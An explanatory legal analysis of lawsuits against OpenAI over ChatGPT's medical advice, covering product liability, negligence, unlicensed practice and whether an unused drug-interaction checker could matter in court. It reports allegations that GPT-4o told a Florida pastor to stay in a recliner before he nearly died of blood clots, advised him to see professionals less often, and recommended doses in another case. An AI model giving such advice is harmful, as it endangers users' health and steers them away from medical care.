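The suits over ChatGPT's medical advice combine several legal theories. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective design even if it was careful. Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the company did not disclose dangers it should have disclosed, and an unlicensed-practice claim alleges that the chatbot's advice amounts to practising medicine without a licence.

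Sam Nelson's parents rely on all of these, as does Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida who sued OpenAI in 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o advised him to stay in a recliner and limit his movement, and that he then nearly died from blood clots in his lungs. His suit isn't about drug combinations, but he also claims that ChatGPT advised him to see a professional less often as the conversations went on. This is relevant to routing because a warning that software inserts doesn't become less frequent in this way. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, a law firm's summary, counts eight claims in the suit, one of them under a recent California law on AI and health.

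These claims face a dispute over whether a chatbot is a product. Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, asks whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A missing interaction check would arguably be a design issue.

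### How an unused checker could matter in court

No court appears to have considered whether an assistant should have used an interaction checker, so what follows is analysis. In California, a plaintiff can argue that a design's risks outweigh its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The jury can consider whether a safer design was feasible, along with its cost and drawbacks. Many other states make the plaintiff prove that a reasonable alternative existed.

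A plaintiff could easily show that adding a checker is feasible, since hospitals have used checkers for decades and suppliers now sell connections for AI systems. The drawbacks would be harder to dismiss. The company could cite the false warnings and the disappointing alert trials, though the plaintiff could reply that patients in those trials already had professional care.

The plaintiff would also have to show that the checker would have made a difference. Nelson's parents would struggle to show this if the database had no record for kratom, and ChatGPT had already called the combination dangerous. Someone who bled after an assistant approved warfarin with Bactrim would have a much stronger case, because a standard checker would have flagged the pair.

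American courts don't treat common practice as a complete defence to negligence, so a company could be found negligent for not using a checker even if its competitors don't use one either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few owners supplied them.

A company that installs a checker still faces legal risk. If lookup is optional, the logs could contain evidence that the model skipped the check. If lookup is forced, they could contain evidence that the database returned "Major" and the model's answer reassured the user anyway. Either record would be damaging in court, so a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to choose a hard gate or no checker at all. But a company without a checker can still be liable for the harm.

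Adding a checker after an injury can also give plaintiffs evidence against the company. California generally doesn't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, but in 1974 its Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict product liability cases. The court doubted that allowing it would deter mass producers from improving their products, because leaving a product dangerous would expose them to more lawsuits.

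A checker would give an operator less protection against a claim of unlicensed practice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that Nelson's parents base this claim on the doses ChatGPT recommended. An assistant acts more like a doctor when it tells a person which medicine to stop than when it reports a database entry and names the source, as a reference book would. The FDA's decision not to enforce its device rules wouldn't protect an operator from any of these claims.

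Both suits are in San Francisco Superior Court, and neither appears to have a published ruling on the merits. The court's order grouping earlier cases is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the title is an administrative label and doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is legally a product.
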